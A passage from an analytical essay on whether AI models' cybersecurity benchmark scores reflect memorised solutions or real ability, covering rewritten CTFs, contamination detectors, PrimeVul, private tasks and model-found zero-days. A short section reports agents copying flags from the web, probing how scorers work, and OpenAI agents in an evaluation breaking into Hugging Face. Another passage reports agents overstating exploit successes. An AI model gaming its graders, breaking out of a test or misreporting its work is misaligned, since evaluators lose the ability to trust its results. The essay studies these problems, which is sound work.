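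In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to CTFs. Their program, Evolve-CTF, turns a puzzle written in Python into a family of 24 versions, including the original. It can rename everything in the code and insert useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, or all four at once. It can also run the code through an obfuscator, which encrypts the text inside the program and compresses the whole file. They built families from two Cybench puzzles and 14 InterCode-CTF puzzles, then ran nine models in 13 configurations, with five attempts at each version.

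| Change to the code | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Renaming | 97.3% |
| Useless comments | 97.0% |
| Useless conditions | 95.1% |
| Useless functions | 94.3% |
| Useless loops | 88.5% |
| All four insertions | 64.0% |
| Renaming and all four insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscator | 28.4% |

Renaming lowered the score by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that the models weren't relying on familiar names. Honarvar and colleagues had also chosen puzzles that leading models could already solve reliably, so any memorised puzzles were likely to be included.

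However, a model that has read a solution to the puzzle may recognise the task from its description and follow the same steps, even if the variables have been renamed. A stable score therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on the exact text, but it doesn't rule out recall of the solution.

A large fall is also hard to interpret, because someone who had never seen the puzzle would find the cluttered version harder too. The drops from the four kinds of insertion used separately add up to 17.1 points, but combining them lowered the score by 34 points, even though the combined version contains roughly as much extra code as each of the others. Agents made 8,776 tool calls on the combined version and 4,440 on the originals, mostly because they had to search for the lines that mattered. Across all versions, 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens and only 1.1% from submitting wrong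 flags. The models seem to have failed because the code took longer to read, not because they could no longer use a memorised answer.

The results on the obfuscated puzzles are some evidence that the models weren't recalling the flags themselves. The rewriting presumably leaves the flag unchanged, so a model that remembered it could have submitted it without reading the code. Yet the models scored only 28.4% overall. Three of the 16 puzzles require little more than running the supplied program, so obfuscation hardly matters for them. If the models always solved those three, they solved only about 12% of the other 13. Most of the time, they evidently didn't remember the flags or didn't trust their memory.

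A better test would also rewrite puzzles that the models can't have seen. Suppose renaming lowered the score by 10 points on old puzzles and by 8 points on new ones of similar difficulty. The 8 points would measure sensitivity to names, so only 2 of the 10 points could be due to recall. Honarvar and colleagues used only public puzzles, so their results don't allow this comparison.

They also ran four of the models at both an ordinary and a high reasoning setting, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. They scored each configuration by how often it outperformed another on the same version of a puzzle, counting ties as half a win. High reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 56.1%, and it barely changed the scores of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max. The original puzzles were so easy that extra reasoning could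 help little, and it may have used up tokens that the agents needed for other work. This doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant for building a browser exploit.

### Measuring memorisation in the model

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to measure how much code models benefit from having seen a task before. They define a model's *memorisation advantage* as

ma(M, x, y) = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|,

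where x is text from the training data of model M, x′ is a similar text that the model hasn't seen, and p is the probability that the model produces the output y.

They didn't have full knowledge of the training data, so they measured how sensitive each model was to small changes in its input. When the input was code, they renamed more and more variables with random names, in five steps. When it was a description in words, they used another language model to paraphrase it and arranged five versions by their distance from the original. The model answered each version three times, and its sensitivity was the largest fall in performance from one step to the next:

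sensitivity = max over k of (performance at step k − performance at step k + 1).

Suppose one model scores 0.9 on the original and the first two changed versions, then 0.4 on the other three. Its sensitivity is 0.5. Another model starts at 0.9 and also finishes at 0.4, but it falls by 0.1 at every step, so its sensitivity is only 0.1. The method assumes that scores fail suddenly when a model has memorised the answers and gradually when it understands the task. Djiré and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-4o, which failed abruptly at completing an altered Shakespeare poem but declined gradually on a recent BBC text.

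Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of being in training data. On CVEFixes, a collection of security patches and the vulnerable code they fixed, it was below 0.1 for every model, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 on the other five vulnerability benchmarks. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs, it was between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other bug-repair benchmarks. They suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from this material instead of memorising it.

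They also give reasons to doubt this. If the same code appeared many times in the training data, a model may have memorized it so well that small changes no longer affect its answer. Renaming variables may be too weak a change to expose recall, as the results for rewritten CTFs also suggest. High sensitivity to changes is ambiguous too, because it may mean that the model lacks the knowledge of the subject needed to handle an unfamiliar version.

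Low sensitivity doesn't show that a model can do the task. A model that calls every function vulnerable has a sensitivity of zero, because renaming variables never changes its answer. Models may behave this way in practice, since half of those in Fort's patched-code test gave the same answer to both versions every time.

Chance probably raises some of the high values, because the measure takes the largest of several falls in score. If answers are marked simply right or wrong, changing one of the three answers to a version changes that version's score by 0.33. Both the low values for CVEFixes and the high values elsewhere are therefore weak evidence about whether the models were recalling the datasets' contents.

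### Hiding contamination from detectors

Many contamination detectors look for text that a model predicts unusually well, which may mean the text was in its training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained each model on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish those questions from the half kept out of training.

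Wang and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen training question above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing scores 50%. On a contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best detector scored 89%, and a simpler one based on how well the model predicts the text scored 75%. After brief reinforcement learning on other questions, those scores fell to 80% and 61%.

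The model still benefited from the leaked questions, scoring 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same kinds of training without the leak. Wang and colleagues traced the loss of evidence to *clipping*, a common technique that limits how far a single training step can change the model. When they removed clipping, the simpler detector lost about 2 points instead of 14. A company could therefore hide contamination by accident if it trains a reasoning model in the usual way.

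Contamination was even harder to detect when it came at the end of training. Training one finished reasoning model on the leaked questions raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, and most detectors did little better than guessing on the four models tested this way. The models' confidence rose by about the same amount on unseen questions as on leaked ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how to solve questions of that kind, not just memorised the solutions. If so, what a model learns from leaked tasks can also help it with new ones, which makes it harder to separate instance recall from ordinary learning.

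These experiments tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks unrelated to security, so the exact figures may not apply to leading models on CyberGym. But leading models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so a detector's failure to find contamination would be poor evidence that a security score is unaffected by it. The one detector in the study that works by altering the text scored only 51% on Qwen even before reinforcement learning, which is another reason for caution about the low values for CVEFixes.

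### PrimeVul and the effect of cleaner data

Researchers can also clean the dataset itself. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced the PrimeVul dataset to correct the duplicate functions and inaccurate labels in older collections of vulnerable code. If the same code appears in both the training set and the test set, a model can recognise it without understanding the flaw. PrimeVul's deduplication process standardised the formatting of each function, computed a short fingerprint from the result, and kept only one function with each fingerprint. This removes copies that differ only in spacing, but a copy with one renamed variable would have a different fingerprint and could remain in the dataset.

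*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing in the strictest tests.

We can't attribute the whole fall to duplicates, because the labels changed as well. PrimeVul also splits its functions by date, as *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) notes, so models are tested on later code than they trained on. The training data matters too. The 3.09% probably comes from a model trained on the older data. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites higher F1 scores, 18% to 21%, for the original study's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, but even 21% is far below 68%.

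Most of the apparent improvement in PrimeVul scores since 2024 could come from a different mix of vulnerable and safe functions. *TREAT* (2025) reports 69.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on single functions. Those two figures are possible together only if at least 43% of the test functions were vulnerable, compared with about 3% in the full dataset. A model that labels every function vulnerable gets an F1 score of 67% when half of them are vulnerable, and 6% when 3% are.

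PrimeVul's 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions are a better test. According to *AEGIS* (2026), the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. In 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models on 200 of these pairs. They showed each model one function at a time and gave credit for a pair only if the model judged both versions correctly.

| Model | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
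| Grok 4.3 | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7% |

GPT-4 judged 13% of pairs correctly in 2024, so scores on this measure have hardly improved in two years. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. The models do worse because they usually give both versions the same verdict. On a larger set that Cichoń and Dmitruk assembled from PrimeVul and other sources, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions as vulnerable in 82% of pairs. It still had the highest F1 score of the seven models, at 67%, but flagging every function would have given the same score.

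The ranking in the table is also misleading, because some correct pairs are lucky guesses. A model that flags each function as vulnerable at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses just as many, calling the patched version vulnerable and the vulnerable one safe. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones removes the effect of guessing. On the larger set, Qwen3-8B judged 20.7% of pairs correctly and reversed 11.2%, leaving 9.5 points. Opus 4.8 judged 17.7% correctly but reversed 1.9%, leaving 15.8 points.

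PrimeVul came out before these models, so its functions and labels could have been in their training data. But the models showed little sign of recall, since they would have scored far higher if they could reliably remember which version of a function came from before the patch. We can't infer the same about exploit tasks, because a published walkthrough may be easier for a model to remember than the label on one of 200,000 functions.

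The models saw a single function and had no tools, but some of these functions are vulnerable only because of how other code uses them. The low scores therefore don't mean that modern systems can't recognise a patch. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that a system of several agents, which first works out what the code is supposed to do, reached 64% on the 435 pairs. This suggests that how a model examines the code matters a lot for this task.

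They also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models as they read the code. In pairs of similar length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time. For six of the models, they also ranked the versions using the models' written verdicts, which put the vulnerable one first in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. So the models' internal activity differs between the versions in ways their answers don't reflect. However, the classifier mostly detected code that patches add, and its score fell to 55% when the patch had removed code, so it may have learned to recognize patches more than vulnerabilities.

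### Generated tasks

A program that generates tasks can give every model a problem that didn't exist before the test. For the picture viewer, it could create a new file format each time, change the names and sizes, and leave out the length check in a different function. It could also make a safe version of each program that includes the check. Because the generator determines which version is vulnerable, the test can measure false alarms without inferring labels from old patches.

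Djiré and colleagues recommend generated tasks as one way to reduce leakage. But a model can still learn patterns in the generator's tasks, such as a method for solving each of the 50 puzzle types in Muzsai and colleagues' cryptography generator. It could then do well on any number of new puzzles of those types without being able to solve any other type. To test for this, researchers would have to keep whole types out of training.

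Generated flaws may also be less varied than real ones. A generator leaves out a length check because its author programmed it to, while a programmer might leave one out because two teams misunderstood each other or an old assumption stopped being true. Success on generated tasks is therefore good evidence that a model isn't recalling specific tasks from its training data, but weaker evidence that it will find flaws in real software.

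### Private tasks

Keeping a test private lets experts write realistic tasks without exposing the solutions to future models. Irregular does this with its Atomic Tasks, each of which tests a basic offensive skill such as analysing encryption or taking apart a network protocol. Its experts design the tasks to avoid overlap with public puzzles, and the company publishes only combined results.

Irregular reports that the best score on Cybench, a public benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Contamination could have caused some of that rise, and Irregular notes that the published chart shows reduced scores for some older models for this reason. But scores on Irregular's hardest private tasks also rose sharply during 2025. If those tasks stayed secret, models can't have improved on them by recalling the solutions, so at least some of the improvement on Cybench is probably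 real too.

Because the tasks are secret, readers have to trust Irregular about what they measure. Readers can't check whether a "hard" task has an unintended shortcut or whether the scorer accepts wrong answers. Outsiders do find such errors in public benchmarks, as Ding and Wu did when they audited CyberGym. Irregular also averages its results over the best models available at each point in time, so readers can't tell whether one model or all of them improved.

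Using a private test can expose its tasks. An evaluator usually has to send them to a company's servers to test a model that runs there. Irregular has used a fixed set of tasks with successive models. A promise from the company not to train on the tasks would help, but outsiders can't easily verify it. An evaluator could make its results easier to check by having an independent auditor rerun a random sample, or by publishing old tasks once it has replaced them. Irregular has published the methodology of CyScenarioBench, which lets outsiders judge the design but not the individual tasks.

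### Leakage during the test

Rewriting a task doesn't stop an agent from looking up the original on the web, as one agent did when it copied flags for old competition puzzles. This is leakage rather than recall, because the answer doesn't have to be in the model's training data.

An agent may also learn how the scorer works and pass without doing the task. If the scorer for the picture viewer only checked that a crash report existed, the agent could write a fake report and never open a picture. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

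Leakage is usually easier to detect than recall. If the agent opened a published solution or read the scorer's files, a complete record of the run will show it, and the evaluator can exclude that run. When a model remembers a solution, the record may show only that it quickly wrote a working exploit, as a skilled researcher might. Giving each run a new random flag prevents the agent from copying an old flag, but not from copying the method.

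Whether to exclude a run also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone attacking a system through an N-day would search for a public exploit first, so an evaluator estimating the danger from attackers should let the agent do the same. In a study of how well the model can work out an exploit for itself, a run in which it found a public one would be misleading.

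## Unknown vulnerabilities found in real software

A model that finds a zero-day, a flaw nobody knew about, can't be recalling it from its training data. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for testing Mythos Preview on real software, and they conclude that such a discovery "must be genuine". A private task also rules out recall, but only if the evaluator has kept it secret.

This is a good argument against instance recall if the flaw really was unknown. It doesn't exclude domain knowledge or recall of a similar flaw, and Carlini and colleagues don't claim that it does. They credit language models with wide knowledge of past bugs and note that most human experts also reuse known classes of flaw. A genuine zero-day could therefore be either an old mistake repeated in a new program or a flaw unlike anything the model had read.

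### Old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw combines the wraparound error from Fort's tests with a normally harmless mistake, a missing check on the start of a range of sequence numbers. Together, they let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. Mythos Preview found the flaw during a search of about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The harness tells each agent to focus on a different file, so the thousand runs were not all attempts at this flaw.

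Missing range checks and wraparound errors are both textbook bug classes, so domain knowledge would have led the model to look for them. It still had to infer that two seemingly incompatible conditions could both hold in this code. A report about another program could have supplied that inference only if that program had nearly the same logic. GPT-OSS-120b, a small model, also made the inference when Fort gave it the relevant code.

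*Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by the internet registry APNIC, describes an outside replication in which a model reproduced the OpenBSD crash on a virtual machine. The author had to steer the model by hand at first, but later investigations ran without steering after the author improved the prompts and record-keeping. The flaw was already public, so the replication confirms that it is real but is weaker evidence that another model could have discovered it.

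The FFmpeg flaw arises because a table uses one special value to mean "empty", but a counter elsewhere in the code can reach the same value. The program then treats an empty entry as a real one and writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Mythos Preview's search took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000 and also found other important flaws.

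People have tested FFmpeg heavily with *fuzzers*, programs that generate millions of unusual inputs and watch for crashes. Ordinary videos never bring the counter near the special value, and random changes to them are unlikely to do so. Someone reading the code can see that the counter might reach that value, even without such a video. The FFmpeg flaw is therefore good evidence that understanding the code helped the model, even if it already knew that special values can cause this kind of problem.

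The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw is less informative about reasoning because buffer overflows like it are among the best documented flaws. Carlini and colleagues call it relatively simple and conclude from it that models can search nearly every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. A flaw can survive for 17 years because it is subtle or because few people looked, so its age is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

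### Searching for relatives of known flaws

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a pipeline that extracts patterns from old published vulnerabilities and searches other programs for similar mistakes. Specialised agents judge the results, then a security engineer confirms them. The security company Trail of Bits found the models "especially effective" at this work, which uncovered many additional flaws.

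A flaw can be unknown to the software's maintainers and still closely resemble a published one. Finding such a flaw would satisfy Carlini and colleagues' argument even if the model had done little more than match a pattern. But the pipeline gives the model the old flaws, so we can't infer from its success how often models recall similar flaws on their own.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) comes closer to distinguishing whether models remember bugs or discover them. It tested models on *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule about what it should do, usually without crashing. The picture viewer would have a logic bug if it showed one user's private pictures to another. The researchers used 21 known bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, in four open-source projects and gave each model the source code from before the patch. According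 to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), a model got credit for a bug if one of its inputs made the old and patched versions behave differently.

The researchers also asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. They included invented bugs to measure how often the models would falsely report recalling one. Of the 21 real bugs, 12 were recalled by at least one model and the other nine by none.

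| Model | Bugs it recalled | Found among the 12 that some model recalled | Found among the 9 that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 8 to 11 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the bugs in the recalled group and 56% of the nine in the other, a gap of 28 points. Opus 4.5, which recalled nothing, had a gap of 22 points (33% and 11%), so the nine bugs are probably just harder. The two gaps differ by about 6 points, while a single bug in the smaller group changes that group's score by 11. Recall may have helped Mythos 5.2, but these results are only weak evidence that it helped much.

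The rise from one to five of the nine bugs that weren't recalled is better evidence of improved ability. It isn't conclusive, because a model may recognise a bug in the code even if it couldn't describe the bug beforehand. Each run could also submit up to 1,000 inputs, and the researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning.

An earlier model, Mythos 5, found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the source code as an agent, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. Much of the difficulty was evidently working out what the program should do. When the researchers combined the model with fuzzing, or with software that determines which inputs reach which parts of a program, it found none of the bugs without being told the rule.

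### Walkthroughs and recent patches

A model can recall more about known flaws than about unknown ones. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities filed in 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. However, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, including one for CVE-2024-1086, so its work on that flaw is weak evidence that it could have devised an exploit unaided.

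Carlini and colleagues don't think prior knowledge explains the two exploits they describe in detail, because the model wrote equally sophisticated ones for zero-days. This argument is reasonable, but most of the zero-day exploits were still secret in April, so readers couldn't compare them with the two described. The researchers published digital fingerprints of some of the files, which will let people confirm later that the files existed but don't reveal their contents.

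Newer flaws offer a cleaner test. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models recent security patches and asked them to work backwards to an exploit, as attackers do with N-days. The researchers switched off the models' safeguards, so refusals should affect the results less than in many other comparisons.

The first part of the study used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which ran without the rest of the browser. Each model received the source code changes but not the developers' test for the flaw, and had no internet access. It had three attempts per flaw, with three million tokens for each. A crash counted only if it occurred in the old version and not in the patched one. The model then had three more attempts to turn a crash into an exploit that could read a secret file.

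The second part used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from compiled programs, automatically reconstructed code, and Microsoft's short public notice. An exploit had to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

| Model | Firefox flaws crashed | Firefox flaws exploited | Windows flaws crashed | Windows flaws exploited |
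|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 | 18 of 21 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 | 15 of 21 | 0 |

Even the much smaller gap in crashes may understate how far apart the models are at that step. Given 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. A table that counts a flaw as solved if any of three attempts succeeds partly hides this difference in reliability.

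All 21 Windows flaws date from after the models' training cutoffs, according to Xiao and colleagues. They make no such claim about the Firefox flaws, but most of those fixes probably also came too late to be in the training data, because they shipped in February and March 2026 and had typically been public for only 19 days. If the dates are right, instance recall can't explain Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits. The model could still have recalled general techniques for attacking Windows, which people have published for decades.

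The hard step in this study appeared to be combining the parts of an exploit. Opus 4.8 achieved several parts of a Windows exploit, including the ability to read and write memory that should be off limits, but failed to combine them. Mythos Preview combined them at an average cost of about $2,000 per exploit. The models had the patch, so better searching for flaws can't explain the gap, but better reasoning or more training on exploit building could.

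### Techniques that experts hadn't seen

Finding a new flaw doesn't require a new technique. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited a known V8 flaw, CVE-2023-6702, in a new way, and its exploit followed the same plan that Lee had discussed only in private. This is better evidence of originality than many zero-days, even though the zero-day argument doesn't apply to a known flaw.

Lee can only vouch for the publications he knows of, though. Cheng and colleagues report this as a single case, found by closely reading a few of the model's attempts, so we can't tell how often the model does this.

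OpenAI reports that, in a sample of 166 Linux exploits, its researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to outside experts in kernel exploitation. Enter.co's *OpenAI* reports that at least five of the techniques attack a program's data and another causes a program to treat one type of data as another. OpenAI hasn't published the details for safety reasons, so other researchers can't look for earlier examples. A technique may also have appeared in several of the exploits, so we can't calculate what share of the 166 used something new.

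### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

Those exploits come from OpenAI's much larger project on the Linux kernel. In mid-October 2026, its researchers ran an automated pipeline with an upcoming model on the latest kernel version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives most of the results below, and Enter.co gives the number of targets.

| Stage | Result |
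|---|---|
| Choose code that an ordinary user can reach | 5,034 targets, about 7% of the kernel |
| Search that code | 2,308 possible flaws |
| Trigger the flaws on virtual machines | 1,724 reproduced |
| Build exploits that give full control | 1,169 exploits |
| Group exploits of the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The agents reproduced 74.7% of the candidates. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model accounted for 3% of the remaining findings, which would be about 18 of the 584. The 3% figure depends on how OpenAI sorted the failures, since a flaw that nobody can trigger may not be real. Even so, about three in four candidates were real flaws, a far higher share than small models achieved without a way to check their findings.

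The agents' reports of their own exploits weren't always reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. These 20 attacks were real, and they suggest that the agents could find another vulnerability while working on an exploit, but they didn't show that the assigned flaws were exploitable. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check, as had also been necessary for ExploitGym.

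In July, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits, according to Enter.co. The October total was 5.7 times as high, but spending also rose, from $513,690 to $1,213,430. Dividing spending by exploits gives a cost of about $3,090 per exploit in July and $1,280 in October, a 2.4-fold improvement. Some of that gain may come from changes to the pipeline or to the price of the model. TechRadar describes the October model as a cyber model, so specialized security training may also have contributed, as it did for GPT-6 Cyber.

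OpenAI found the ten new techniques in a sample of 166, the same number as July's total. This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the techniques came from GPT-5.6 Sol and are not direct evidence about the newer model.

Some of the 948 flaws may not have been zero-days when the agents found them. By the end of the ten-day project, Linux developers had patched 61 of them and prepared patches for another 43, and people were publicly reporting and discussing 299. OpenAI's own reports could have prompted some of these patches and discussions, but Help Net Security quotes the company thanking the wider security community for contributing findings. Most of the flaws probably still postdate the model's training. For any that were public earlier, we would need to know when they became public and whether the agents could search the web.

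### Anthropic's five attack chains

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes attacks by an unreleased research model on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Several of the attacks combine flaws that would do limited damage individually. The Chrome attack uses two flaws to take over the process that displays web pages and two more to escape the sandbox around it.

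According to Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android*, a platform ran many copies of the model in parallel over several months. Some read code while others looked for ways to reach protected data or get round a program's restrictions. When source code wasn't available, the model could use tools that analyse compiled programs. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* adds that the model also tested the Android attack on a real phone. The setup therefore combined reasoning, tools, feedback and a large amount of computing power.

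In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but hadn't managed to exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. By October, the research model had found a flaw in the kernel's networking code and used it twice, once to learn how the memory was arranged and once to take control of a server remotely. This suggests progress, but the two attempts involved different flaws and may have used different harnesses, so we can't attribute all of it to the model.

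Outside evidence supports parts of the account. Google assigned identifiers to 62 flaws Anthropic had reported in Chrome, including 13 sandbox escapes, and credited Anthropic's researchers and Claude for several. However, Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) reports that The Hacker News couldn't confirm the Android fix in public records, and that the public entry for the Windows flaw lists a different component than Anthropic does. The two descriptions may be compatible, because both components handle the same kind of web traffic.

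The human contribution is harder to judge. Anthropic says the model started from brief instructions and needed little help, but Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* points out that the company doesn't explain how much its researchers did at each stage. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that the results were published without independent replication. Outsiders can't try to replicate them with the same model because it isn't publicly available.

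### Failures and missing comparisons

Companies publish their most impressive discoveries, and repeated attempts can make an unreliable model look dependable. An early case from 2025 is unusual because the researcher, Heelan, also reported his failures. His *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding a zero-day in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code with OpenAI's o3, without tools or an agent harness. He had been testing models on another flaw in the same code, which o3 found in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

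At o3's rate, 50 independent runs would find the flaw at least once about 98% of the time. A report of the discovery alone would omit nearly all the failures. Heelan's result also shows that a model can find a zero-day without tools, although he chose the code and could judge the model's answers himself.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 6,202 findings that it rated high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90% as real. This is strong evidence that the whole system produces few false alarms, at least among the findings that people reviewed. It doesn't show how many flaws the scans missed, which is harder to count.

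Researchers could estimate how many flaws go unfound by running two independent searches and counting the overlap, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are the same. The second search found half of the first search's flaws, so its 50 are probably about half of the total. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 flaws. The two searches together found 80, so they missed about 20. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches tend to find the easier flaws.

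To find what caused the successes, researchers would have to vary the model and the harness separately on the same unexamined programs, with equal budgets. Experts could also judge how closely each flaw resembles a published one, without knowing which system found it. The OpenBSD, Linux and browser searches weren't designed for this, and none of them removed the tools, the feedback or the extra attempts while keeping the rest the same.
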